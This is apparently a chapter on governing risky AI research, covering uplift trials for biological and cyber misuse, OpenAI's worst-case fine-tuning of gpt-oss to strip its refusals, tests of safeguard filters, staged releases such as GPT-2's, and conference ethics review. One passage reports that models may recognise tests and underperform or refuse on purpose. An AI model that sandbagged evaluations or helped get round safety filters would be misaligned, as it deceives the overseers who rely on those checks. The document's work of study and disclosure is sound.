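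On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5% without language models and 28% with them, while experts scored 22%. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests where the two groups could be compared. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could not use models. On one of the long virology tasks, the models made no clear difference, perhaps because the researchers had given everyone the key scientific paper.

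These results are compatible with the laboratory trial and suggest that models give novices knowledge more readily than practical success. We can't learn much from either study about attackers who are already trained. Anthropic therefore asked biologists with doctorates but no weapons expertise to write a detailed plan for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each plan for 18 possible critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure, and counted how many it contained.

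| Group | Participants | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, in an earlier trial | 10 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |

People with Mythos Preview also did significantly better than six people who had only the internet. No plan was complete, and the average number of failures was well above 1.8, the threshold below which Anthropic would have considered the result notable. But the groups were small. People with Opus 4.6 did worse on average than people with the older Opus 4.5, who had the same 16 working hours but four days to use them instead of three. The extra day, the choice of participants or chance could explain this difference, and any of them could also account for part of the apparent improvement with Mythos Preview.

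### OpenAI's worst case for an open model

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can retrain it, so a developer that tests only the version it plans to release may badly underestimate the danger. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make its larger version as dangerous as they could (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They imagined an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars for computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

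The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests until it almost never refused. On one set of questions about biological threats, the release version scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained version did better than the human experts. They then trained the model further on biology tasks, with access to a web browser. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 competition-style hacking puzzles and tested it on harder puzzles and simulated computer networks.

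They compared the results with those of o3, which OpenAI had judged below its "High" level of risk in both fields, and those of three open-weight models from Chinese companies. In biology, the retrained model did slightly better than o3 on one of OpenAI's own tests and worse on the rest. In tests run with SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 percentage points better than DeepSeek's open model. It was worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

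In cybersecurity, the additional training made little difference. The model still performed below o3, and every model scored 0% on the simulated networks unless it received hints. This suggests that none of them could carry out a long attack alone, but it doesn't show which is closest to being able to. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. That many tries might be feasible for someone searching public code for weaknesses, but would probably attract attention on a live system.

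OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach the High level. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology. It found that another open model already performed as well or nearly as well on most tests, and it released the weights.

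The study was unusually demanding, because OpenAI used its best training methods against its own model. But the training data were fairly limited, the tools were basic, and some differences were too small to separate from noise. Wallace and colleagues did not retrain the competing models, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already do and made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. Because small advances add up, they recommend judging the absolute level of risk as well as the risk each model adds.

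Cybersecurity researchers are also studying what people achieve with AI. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) reports how competitors in a live 24-hour event worked with AI, while autonomous agents attempted the same problems. The comparison is useful because an attacker may not need to be involved at every step. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) follows one novice using an AI security tool for almost a year and compares the results with those of 29 earlier competitors. Such a study can show how someone learns, but with one participant it can't separate the effect of the tool from that person's talent.

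### Testing the safeguards

Tests of a model's abilities usually remove or avoid its safeguards, so developers have to test the safeguards separately. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has filters that detect cybersecurity requests and pass them to an older model, Opus 4.8. Anthropic reports that with the filters on, Fable 5 performed about as well as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests. Mythos 5, which Anthropic tested without such filters, scored far higher on tasks such as turning software weaknesses into working attacks. The comparison is good evidence that the filters catch undisguised requests, but attackers would disguise theirs. Anthropic pays outsiders who find ways past its biology filters.

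In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants with access to the models gave no sign of difficulty with the safeguards. The researchers concluded that these safeguards hardly reduce dangerous use, but this evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Many benchmark questions are harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, and Wallace and colleagues saw substantial refusals on only one of their four internal biology tests. Some participants may have had no difficulty because they asked nothing that the safeguards should block.

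Even an excellent filter protects people only where it is running. In September 2026, The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that a setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and record-keeping for conversations with contractors. A laboratory test of the filters could not have revealed this mistake. Anthropic later had one of its models search the transcripts for harmful biology, and the model flagged 1,197 as high risk, including 757 from Anthropic's own teams.

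### How results mislead

Testers can underestimate a model if they fail to get its best performance, a problem known as weak elicitation. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, models working alone scored 49% on a molecular biology test and novices using models scored 25%, so the novices would have done better by copying a good model's answers. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the people with models never uploaded a photograph for analysis. An attacker with months to practise might use the same models far more effectively.

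Participants can also break the rules of a trial. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a 2025 reporting standard for such tests, warns that people in the control group may use AI after hours or get help from participants who have access to it. Either would make the model appear less useful than it is. Weak incentives can also distort results, since a volunteer may give up when a determined criminal would keep going.

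Experts may be better people to study than novices, though they are harder to recruit. An expert can spot a model's errors and ask it better questions, and starts much closer to being able to cause serious harm. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends designing new trials for experts now, because such trials will be much harder to run. It also leaves open whether trials overestimate or underestimate real effects. Participants in the laboratory trial were given a fully equipped laboratory, which a real attacker would first have to find, but they had only eight weeks.

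A model that recognises a test may underperform or refuse to help, so testers can't tell from a low score alone whether a model lacks an ability or is holding back. Even a version of Mythos 5.1 without its usual safeguards refused or underperformed on a small fraction of risky biology tasks, though this doesn't prove that it recognised the tests. Anthropic believes the refusals and underperformance did not significantly affect its conclusions. High scores can also mislead if the model finds the answers online, so Wallace and colleagues blocked websites that contained solutions to the hacking puzzles.

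Finally, results go out of date quickly. Hong and colleagues published results in February 2026 for models from the previous summer. GovAI points out that careful long-term studies do not fit commercial release schedules, and recommends separate trials about every six months to check whether benchmarks predict real performance. It also advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them. A university group can't repeat its trial for every new model, but it can state which version it tested and when readers should stop relying on the result.

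### Do the tests support the companies' conclusions?

Ho and Berg examined what eight AI companies had published about biological risk by June 2025. They found no published biological tests from xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek. Benchmarks made up about 40% of the tests from Anthropic, 50% from OpenAI and 80% from Google DeepMind, and models had already reached the top of most public benchmarks. Descriptions of the other tests often left out information that readers needed. In one Anthropic trial, people with only the internet scored 25%, and the company would have considered a fivefold increase, to 125%, a significant additional risk. Anthropic did not explain how anyone could score that high or whether the scale went above 100%.

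Ho and Berg accept that companies have a good reason to withhold details that could help someone build a weapon, but argue that this does not explain why they also leave out harmless details such as a scoring range. They also note that companies may have an incentive to test too little, because a worrying result could force them to add costly safeguards.

Anthropic says it strengthened its protections for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training make weapons. Ho and Berg largely agree with that decision, although they think there is only weak evidence that models enable amateurs to make such weapons. The two positions are compatible, since a company needs much less evidence to say that it can't rule out a danger than to say that the danger is low.

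Claims of low risk have therefore drawn stronger criticism. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that catastrophic risk from models automating research was very low, and found that the company's report did not adequately support it. The same difficulty arises with misuse, which that review did not cover, when Anthropic says that a model cannot replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons. The company based this conclusion about Mythos 5.1 largely on weaknesses that small panels of experts observed, including poor strategic judgement and few original ideas. In June 2026 it had called the same conclusion about Mythos 5 "much less clear" than for earlier models, and said that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

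Anthropic has also changed the standard. In April 2026 its threshold for new weapons was whether a model could "significantly help" attackers such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources. The company acknowledged that Mythos Preview and many other models already met a literal reading of this threshold because they made people more productive. It argued that this reading did not match the danger it had in mind, and said it would probably revise the wording. By the time it tested Mythos 5.1, the threshold was whether a model could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The new wording is clearer about what would count as a major change in risk, but harder for a model to meet. Anthropic published both versions, so critics can judge the later results against either one.

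## Deciding what to release and to whom

The voice-cloning group has its estimates and test results and must now decide what to publish. A machine-learning project produces several things that researchers can release separately, and the nonprofit Partnership on AI, whose members include OpenAI, suggests considering each in turn. Here "gated" means that only people the group has checked get access.

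| Part | Open | Delayed or gated | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | Anyone can learn that the method works | Banks get a warning before publication | Nobody can criticise or build on the work |
| Method details | Skilled readers can rebuild the model | Checked researchers get the details on request | Readers take part of the result on trust |
| Code | Others can quickly retrain or adapt the model | Testing code comes out now, training code later | Others must write their own |
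| Data | Anyone can train on the patients' voices, if the patients agreed | Researchers sign a contract, or get a small test set | Nobody can check which accents are missing |
| Weights | Anyone can run and modify the model in private | Clinics get copies under contract | Only the group can run the model |
| Hosted access | Anyone can make voices on the group's servers | Checked clinics get accounts with daily limits | Patients get no voices unless the weights are available |

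Researchers can delay a release until protections are ready, or use a staged release, publishing weaker versions first. They can also announce a fixed date or wait for an event, such as another team nearing publication of similar work. A fixed date commits them to openness and gives others time to prepare, whereas a group that promises to publish "when it is safe" can delay indefinitely.

The group can publish a withheld file later, but it can't recall one that strangers have downloaded. Hosted access is the easiest kind of release to reverse, because the group can close accounts or add a filter for everyone at once, although recordings that people have already made will remain. Gated weights are harder to control, because the group can't see whether a clinic has deleted its copy, even if a contract requires it to. Even weights that a developer hasn't yet shared may leak. In 2022 Stability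 AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on a hosted service before publishing the weights. The weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

A decision about one part of a project can also undo a decision about another. Partnership on AI imagines a team that withholds part of its work but mistakenly publishes enough for a student to reconstruct the system. In another example, a team discovers serious risks halfway through a project, but its funder requires it to publish everything.

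Researchers who delay publication can also lose credit for a discovery. To prevent this, they could publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the finished paper's file. When they later release the paper, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the same file existed when they published the hash.

### How OpenAI released GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that writes text, but withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce believable fake news, product reviews and comments. It first published a version with 124 million parameters, about 8% of the full size. It then released versions with 355 million and 774 million parameters, followed in November by the full version with 1.5 billion. OpenAI's report on the process, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), explains that the time between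 releases allowed the company to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

Outside partners studied GPT-2 in the meantime. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found its writing. The average score out of 10 was 6.07 for the 355-million version, 6.72 for the next largest and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI treated the small increase between the last two as a reason to release the full model. A team at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies used four ideologies as examples to show that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda.

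OpenAI also built a detector that was about 95% accurate on the full model's text, but considered this too low to rely on alone. For example, suppose machines wrote 1,000 of 100,000 articles, and the detector correctly classifies 95% of both the machine-written and the human-written ones. It would flag 950 machine-written articles but also 4,950 human-written ones, so only about one in six flagged articles would be machine-written.

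By November OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though it acknowledged that it could not know of every threat. Other developers had released larger language models since August. OpenAI kept to its plan anyway, to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

Two master's students at Brown University had meanwhile published their own copy of GPT-2 to show that holding it back was futile. One of them, Vanya Cohen, argued that withholding the model slowed research on countermeasures more than it prevented copying, because such models were the best tools for detecting the text they generated. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) also quotes Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, who thought the staged release achieved little because the work was so easy to replicate, but might set a useful precedent.

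The lack of visible misuse can't settle the argument. It could mean that the delay worked, that GPT-2 was never very dangerous, or that nobody noticed the misuse. The episode also exposed a weakness in how companies choose their partners. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) points out that outside auditors may appear to risk losing early access if they share unflattering results, and recommends that a neutral third party decide who gets access.

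### When publication helps defenders

OpenAI called its policy "an experiment in responsible disclosure". In computer security, responsible disclosure means telling a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Its critics also drew on computer security, arguing that attackers would build such models anyway and that defenders needed to study them. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) warns against assuming that what works for software flaws will work for AI.

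Researchers ask whether a piece of knowledge is more useful to attackers or to defenders. Publication helps attackers if they can use the knowledge and would not otherwise have had it. The same conditions apply to defenders, but they also need people to work on a solution, one that is effective, and an affordable way to spread it.

Software flaws often meet these conditions. Programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers might well have found the flaw themselves. Publishing it after warning the software maker therefore tends to help defenders.

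In 2003 a researcher with a background in computer security published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete fix was to replace the master-key system, and locksmiths called him irresponsible.

Shevlane and Dafoe think AI misuse is often harder to defend against than software flaws because it exploits social habits. For example, criminals have imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone, and no software update can change people's habit of recognising one another by voice. A detector for faked voices might require somebody to monitor calls, would sometimes flag genuine callers, and could help attackers train a system to evade it. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

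Publication makes the most difference to people who are skilled enough to use a result but could not have produced it. In a release, an original idea helps experts, code helps the less skilled, and weights help those who can't afford to train a model. The fraudsters in the voice-cloning group's threat model have one programmer and a rented computer, so they would gain much more from the weights than from the paper.

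The framework leaves out every benefit of publication except security, so researchers can't use it alone to decide whether to publish. It also conflicts with the group's method of estimating added harm, which allows for what other teams would have published anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to ignore the argument that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, and to ask what they would want the whole field to do. Their rule would be a poor way to forecast fraud, but it stops teams from justifying a release by saying that another team would publish anyway. When estimating added harm, the group could reasonably count tools that already exist and ignore those that other researchers might release later.

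### Recommendations for researchers, leaders and venues

Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) followed two years of meetings at which some researchers said the consequences of their work were not their concern. It makes two recommendations to each of three groups.

Individual researchers should report what their work contributes, why they did it, what consequences it might have, and how much computing power it used. Knowing the computing power helps readers roughly estimate what it would cost someone else, including an attacker, to build a similar model. The discussion of consequences should focus on what the work adds, and should be longer for a major advance than for a small improvement. Researchers should also regularly discuss consequences with colleagues, for example in seminars.

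Research leaders should review possible harms early and praise people who point them out. Otherwise, researchers may keep quiet because they fear losing funding or worry that a rival will publish first while their paper is under review.

Conferences and journals should have peer reviewers judge how thoroughly authors discuss the consequences of their work. A separate panel from several disciplines should decide whether a paper is too risky to publish as it stands. If it is, the panel should look for a way to publish it in some form, perhaps without certain details or with the code shared only with vetted people. Partnership on AI warns against relying only on the dangers authors describe, because authors would then have a reason to hide the worst ones.

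Partnership on AI acknowledges that its advice could backfire, because authors might understate their contribution to avoid a longer discussion, and a published list of misuses could give criminals ideas. The advice is also voluntary, and some AI research never goes through peer review. Even an official adviser may have limited influence. A US biosecurity board once recommended removing parts of some research but changed its mind when it received a revised manuscript, so nobody found out whether the researchers would have complied.

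### Models that open to selected users first

In 2026 several companies gave selected users early access to their strongest models, mainly because of cybersecurity. The comparison with software flaws works best here, because defenders can use a model to find and repair flaws before attackers get the same model. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* gives this reason for offering early access to governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications companies.

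Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October and first gave it to selected cyber defenders while it tested the safeguards further, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, Claims Strong Cybersecurity Benchmarks* (2026). It planned to widen access through Fairwind, which has more than 650 partners. Applicants to Fairwind must pass a background check, according to KIberblick's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026). Only their internal security teams may use the models, their use is logged, and they may not share their access. On 10 November, Google opened Carbon to businesses, developers who pay, and subscribers to a plan that starts at $100 a month (Keverenge, *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*, 2026). This gave the defenders a head start of 13 days. Some could probably find and patch serious flaws in that time, but an organisation that tests every update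 before installing it would struggle.

Anthropic began by giving about 150 organisations a preview of its Mythos model in April, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026). It now offers one underlying model under two names. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable is open to everyone and has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while organisations in those fields can apply to use Mythos, which lacks the strongest safeguards.

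Governments can also restrict a release. In June, Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, days after announcing them, to comply with a US directive that barred foreign nationals from using them. The government later let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that OpenAI objected to this kind of approval process becoming "the long-term default". OpenAI also gave its own reason for a phased release, saying that Sol did not cross the company's risk threshold but could pose unforeseen risks in combination with other tools.

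Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford, criticised the government's action against Fable. Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) reported that he had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on the model and found no risks beyond those of other publicly available models. Comparing a model with others already available is the right way to judge its marginal risk, though Amazon is a major backer of Anthropic and Stamos works for an AI security company. His objection does not apply directly to companies that choose to restrict their own models. Critics of those companies usually object that a company decides whom to trust, and that small organisations and independent researchers may find it hard to qualify.

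Biological models need other precautions, because vaccines and treatments take much longer to develop than software patches, and some viruses still have no vaccine. One precaution is to leave dangerous material out of the training data. In 2025 the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, released the weights of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA. It had excluded from the training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include humans, other animals and plants. This makes the original model less useful for designing such viruses. But many viral genomes are in public databases, and anyone with the weights can train the model further on those genomes. Checked access, such as Anthropic's for biomedical organisations, makes such retraining harder because the developer keeps the weights, but it also leaves the developer to decide which biologists get access.

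### The case for openness

Partnership on AI thinks researchers should publish most work as openly as possible. One reason is that openness lets others replicate the results. If the voice-cloning group reports that its model works equally well for Scottish and Nigerian speakers, another laboratory needs at least the test recordings and a way to run the model to check the claim. If the group withholds the training code, other scientists can check what the model does but not whether the method caused the improvement.

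Open weights also allow scrutiny that the developer did not plan. Outsiders can examine the model's inner workings, try to remove its watermark and keep testing the same version for years. On a hosted service, the developer can replace the model overnight or close a critic's account. Cohen's argument about GPT-2 also applies here, since people who build detectors for cloned voices need samples to train them on.

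People the developer would never have served can also benefit. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* mentions open-source language models that others may be able to adapt to languages with very little written text. A clinic in a country where the voice-cloning group has no partners could similarly adapt the model to a local language. Patients also have reason to prefer a copy on their own device, because it works without an internet connection, keeps their recordings private, and keeps working after the group's grant runs out.

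Openness can also spread power. When a few companies control the strongest models, they decide who may use them, for what and at what price. One benefit of open models, according to Kapoor and colleagues, is that more people can decide what a model should be allowed to do. Shevlane and Dafoe, though concerned about misuse, note that open research gives outsiders some view of what laboratories are working on, which they need to hold the laboratories accountable. But open weights spread power only among people who can run them. The largest models need expensive hardware, so opening them mostly helps other companies, governments and well-funded universities. This argument for openness is stronger for a voice model that runs on a laptop, because more people can run it, but more people could also use it for fraud.

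Many of these benefits do not require complete openness. A test set and access for a few independent laboratories would allow much of the replication, and offline copies would protect patients if the service closed. But restricted access can't help users nobody thought to include, and it leaves the developer in charge.

### Three options for the voice-cloning model

The group will publish its paper in any case. It could also put the model's weights online or give vetted clinics access to a hosted version. The table uses invented figures to show what each option would add.

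| | Public weights | Hosted access for checked clinics | Paper only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients who get a voice each year | 300 | 200 | 0 |
| Added harm a year, best estimate | $86,000 | $15,000 | Close to zero |
| Added harm a year, high estimate | $387,000 | $60,000 | Close to zero |
| Can the group reverse it? | No | Mostly, by closing accounts | Yes, but too late for some patients |

The high estimate for public weights assumes 400 attempts a year and a success rate of 4%, which the watermark reduces by the same proportion as in the best estimate. For the clinics, the group assumes that stolen accounts and devices lead to 10 extra attempts a year, 3% of which succeed. The high estimate for the clinics assumes 30 extra attempts a year, 4% of which succeed.

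Public weights would help 100 more patients than the clinics would, but would add $71,000 in fraud, or $710 for each additional patient. Some people would accept that. On the high estimates, though, the additional fraud would be $3,270 per additional patient, and total fraud would be $387,000, well above the $250,000 limit that the group gave its outside colleague before testing. If the group published the weights and the high estimates proved right, it could do nothing about the fraud.

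The group also can't fully reverse a decision to publish only the paper, though that option seems cautious. The model needs 30 minutes of speech, and a patient who loses her voice during a two-year delay can't record it afterward.

The group should therefore give clinics access to the system. It can publish the testing code and a small set of recordings from speakers who agreed to public release, and keep the training code and weights private. An association of speech therapists, rather than the four researchers, should decide which clinics qualify. Each patient should receive a voice file that works offline and can speak only in that patient's voice, so a thief could use it to impersonate that patient but nobody else.

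This still leaves out 100 patients a year, so the group should set a date to reconsider, perhaps in 12 months. It could publish the weights if a larger trial and the banks' records bring both estimates below its limits. If fraudsters keep getting into clinic accounts, it should suspend the accounts and repair the service first.

### Justifying a refusal

Researchers who refuse to release something should have to explain their decision as fully as those who release it. They should name the harm they expect, why existing tools don't already make that harm possible, who loses by the refusal, and why a gated or partial release would not be enough. For example, if a patient asked the voice-cloning group why she couldn't have her voice, "fraudsters could misuse it" would not be a sufficient answer.

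The explanation should also disclose any commercial interest in secrecy. Partnership on AI warns that a company could claim to be publishing responsibly when it is really protecting intellectual property. A company that sells access to a model it considers too dangerous to publish may still be honest, because it can monitor and block customers. But it should describe that monitoring and let someone independent check that it works.

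Researchers who decide not to release a model should also set a date to review the decision and state what evidence would change it. Within a year, fraudsters may have better tools from elsewhere, and withholding the model would then protect hardly anyone while still depriving patients of it.

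## Writing the account and having it reviewed

The voice-cloning group has to explain more than a year of work to people who saw none of it. Its paper will be the fullest account most of them ever read. If the group submits the paper to a leading AI conference, it must also answer a fixed list of questions about its methods, its participants and the harm the work might cause.

### What authors must disclose

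NeurIPS bases its questions on its Code of Ethics. It expects authors to say whether people could use their work for theft, fraud, harassment or impersonating public figures. Models with a high risk of misuse should come with safeguards, such as a code of conduct that users must accept. But authors should also give enough information for others to reproduce their results, which is harder if they keep their weights and training code private.

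The NeurIPS (2026) checklist allows that. Authors answer 16 questions with "yes", "no" or "N/A" and add a sentence or two of justification. They may withhold code unless it is central to the contribution, and may restrict access to a model, as long as other researchers have some way to reproduce or verify the results. The voice-cloning group could offer the testing code and recordings it plans to publish, and accounts on the hosted model.

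NeurIPS rejects any paper without a checklist and publishes the final answers with the paper. A "no" is not normally a reason for rejection if the authors explain it. NeurIPS warns that reviewers will think badly of a "no" to the question about whether others can reproduce the experiments, but gives no such warning for the question about effects on society. "N/A" can mean that a question doesn't apply or that the information isn't available, so readers need the justification to know which.

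Many researchers who study language submit to ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing system of the Association for Computational Linguistics. For each question in its *Responsible NLP Research checklist* ("NLP" is natural language processing), they must point to the relevant section of their paper or explain why there isn't one. Misleading answers can lead to rejection without review. Since the EMNLP conference in 2025, each accepted paper has included the completed checklist as an appendix. ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) explains that authors may think harder about answers everyone can read.

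| Subject | NeurIPS | ACL Rolling Review | What the voice-cloning group could report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits of the results | Strong assumptions, few datasets or runs | The same, and few languages | Only a dozen voices tested |
| Possible harm | Good and bad effects, including misuse | Risks, and who benefits or loses | Telephone fraud against people outside the study |
| Release | Safeguards for models with a high risk of misuse | Intended use, and whether it fits the terms on which authors got their data | Access for checked clinics only |
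| Participants | Consent, instructions, pay, risks, ethics approval | The same, and how authors recruited them | What each speaker agreed to |
| Computing | Resources for each experiment, and whether failed ones needed more | Model size and total computing budget | All training runs, including abandoned ones |
| AI tools | Use that is an important, original or unusual part of the method | Any use in research, coding or writing | Agents that wrote code or chose recordings |

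ACL Rolling Review also reminds authors that an ethics board's approval doesn't excuse them from discussing effects on society.

### An empty impact statement and an informative one

Neither conference requires a separate section on societal impact. At NeurIPS, any discussion in the main text counts towards the nine-page limit, so it competes with the results for space. A group in a hurry might write this:

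> Our model could greatly benefit people who are losing their speech. Like all generative technology, it could also be misused. We encourage responsible use and hope that future work will address these risks.

This mentions a benefit and a risk, so the group could truthfully answer "yes" when NeurIPS asks whether the paper discusses both. But with "speech" changed to "sight", the same paragraph would fit a paper on image recognition. A more informative statement, using the project's invented figures, might be:

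> Our model copies a voice from a 30-minute recording of set sentences. We expect clinics to use it for about 200 patients a year. Patients whose speech has already deteriorated may be unable to record enough, and we have tested too few voices to know how well it works for different accents. Fraudsters could adapt the model to imitate people with many hours of speech online and get past a bank's voice check. In a small trial it fooled 18 of 40 listeners, while existing tools fooled 12 of 40. The true difference could be anywhere from slightly negative to 36 percentage points. We estimate that publishing the weights would add $86,000 of fraud a year, or $387,000 on our high estimate, which is above the limit we set before testing. These estimates rely on a guess about the number of future attempts. We are therefore giving access only to checked clinics and keeping the weights and training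 code private. Other researchers can test the model but can't confirm that our training method caused the improvement. We will review the decision in 12 months.

Readers could dispute these figures, and a year later they could ask whether the review took place. The group may worry that such frankness will count against it, but the NeurIPS (2026) handbook tells reviewers to reward authors for being open about limitations and possible harm.

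Most papers need much less. NeurIPS considers it reasonable for a paper that improves generative models to mention deepfakes, but it doesn't require a paper on a general method for training neural networks to point out that someone could use the method to build a deepfake generator faster.

### What authors write in practice

*Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) examines ethics statements from the 2024 ISMIR conference on music information retrieval. The conference offered authors an optional extra page for ethics, but only 37 of 133 papers (28%) used it, and the median statement was 148 words long. Six of the 37 statements only reported an ethics board's approval, and another two didn't discuss the work's ethical effects. The other 29 described possible harms, most often copyright infringement. Five mentioned voice imitation.

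NIME, a conference on new musical instruments, made a statement compulsory. The requirement produced many more statements, and 49 of the 50 AI-related papers from 2024 and 2025 had one. The conference asked about funding, conflicts of interest and consent, and most authors wrote a paragraph on only those subjects.

Barnett and colleagues also read 25 prominent papers on generating music, 20 of which had at least one author from industry. Thirteen discussed ethics, and only two of those raised copyright infringement, compared with 13 of the 29 fuller ISMIR statements. Companies may be wary of admitting that possibility in print. Many of the statements seemed designed to defend the work against criticism. The counts show that authors seldom raise some obvious risks. None of the 25 papers mentioned the environment, although training models uses electricity. But whether a statement is "effective"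 is partly a matter of taste, and one of the three examples Barnett and colleagues recommend comes from an earlier paper by two of them.

### From an ethics flag to a decision

In 2020 NeurIPS required authors to write a statement on the broader impact of their work and piloted a separate ethics review. The conference then had no public guidelines on what counted as an ethical problem. After requests for more structure, NeurIPS (2021) issued guidelines and replaced the compulsory statement with a checklist. The conference adopted its Code of Ethics in April 2023.

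Suppose the voice-cloning group submits its paper to NeurIPS today. An ordinary reviewer, or the area chair who manages the paper's reviews, can raise an ethics flag if the work may breach the Code. Ethics reviewers then read the paper, describe its risks and suggest remedies. They are volunteers who take up to five papers each, mostly during two weeks in July, according to a call for reviewers from NeurIPS (2026). The group sees the ethics reviewers' comments, but not their names, and can reply. The ordinary reviewers and the area chair consider the comments when they judge the paper.

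Ethics reviewers cannot reject a paper, but the program chairs, who run the selection, can reject one on ethical grounds in extreme cases, even if the science is good. NeurIPS doesn't publicly label flagged papers. If it accepts one, the authors decide whether to publish the ethics review, so readers may never learn that anyone objected.

Rejections on ethical grounds have been rare. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions. The chairs accepted eight papers on condition that their authors make changes, and all eight eventually appeared. They rejected one because its authors could not realistically have made the necessary changes in time.

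Deciding which papers to flag was harder. In an experiment that year, two independent committees reviewed the same 882 papers. One flagged 23 and the other 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Chance alone would have produced less than one match, so the flags weren't random, but a paper flagged by one committee still had only about a 13% chance of being flagged by the other. When two ethics reviewers read the same flagged paper, both saw a problem in about 39% of cases, neither did in 35%, and they disagreed in the rest.

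Reviewers also failed to flag papers much like the voice-cloning group's. Late in the process, the chairs searched the submissions for keywords and found unflagged work on generating faces and voices. They recommended making such searches routine.

Mistaken flags remained common the next year. In *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*, Luccioni, Raji and colleagues (2022) found no apparent ethical problem in 103 of 419 flagged papers in the main part of the conference. Reviewers had given no explanation for more than 112 flags. In a separate track for datasets and benchmarks, 31 of 81 flagged papers had confirmed problems, four of them severe enough for the ethics chairs to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance.

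In 2023 reviewers in the main track had to name at least one area of concern. That year the share of dataset papers that were flagged fell from 25% to 11%, which NeurIPS (2023) interpreted as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. It could equally mean that reviewers had become more reluctant to flag papers. The conference's two retrospectives also give different counts for 2022, so the size of the fall is uncertain.

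When a reviewer flags a paper for ethical concerns at ACL Rolling Review, ethics chairs check the flag first and send the paper to ethics reviewers only if necessary. This filter is useful because many reviewers flag a paper merely for lacking an ethics section, according to the *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*. Under ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing*, ethics reviewers look for a risk of harm "outside the current norms" of the field. This standard discourages them from imposing personal views, but it could let through a harmful practice that most of the field has adopted.

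### Whether flags change the research

A flagged paper that one conference rejects can go to another. Kento Nishi and three colleagues at MIT and Harvard followed such papers in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*. They studied the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another leading machine-learning conference, because it publishes every submission and its reviews, even if the paper is rejected.

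The researchers collected 47,893 ICLR submissions from 2021 to 2026 and found ethics flags on 2,498. The number of flagged papers rose from 107 in 2022, the first year with public flags, to 1,100 in 2026. Of the flagged papers, 1,857 had been rejected or withdrawn. The researchers searched a publications database for later versions of these, compared 601 likely matches by hand and confirmed 446 resubmissions. For each, they identified the reviewer's concern and checked what the authors had done about it.

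| Change after the flag | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None visible | 217 | 48.7% |
| Mainly rhetorical, such as a new paragraph on limitations or harm | 153 | 34.3% |
| Both procedures (such as consent or access) and methods (such as data or evaluations) | 57 | 12.8% |
| Mainly procedures | 14 | 3.1% |
| Mainly methods | 5 | 1.1% |

Only 76 papers (17%) showed a change in the research itself. Some authors removed information that identified people, obtained an ethics board's review or restricted access to their data.

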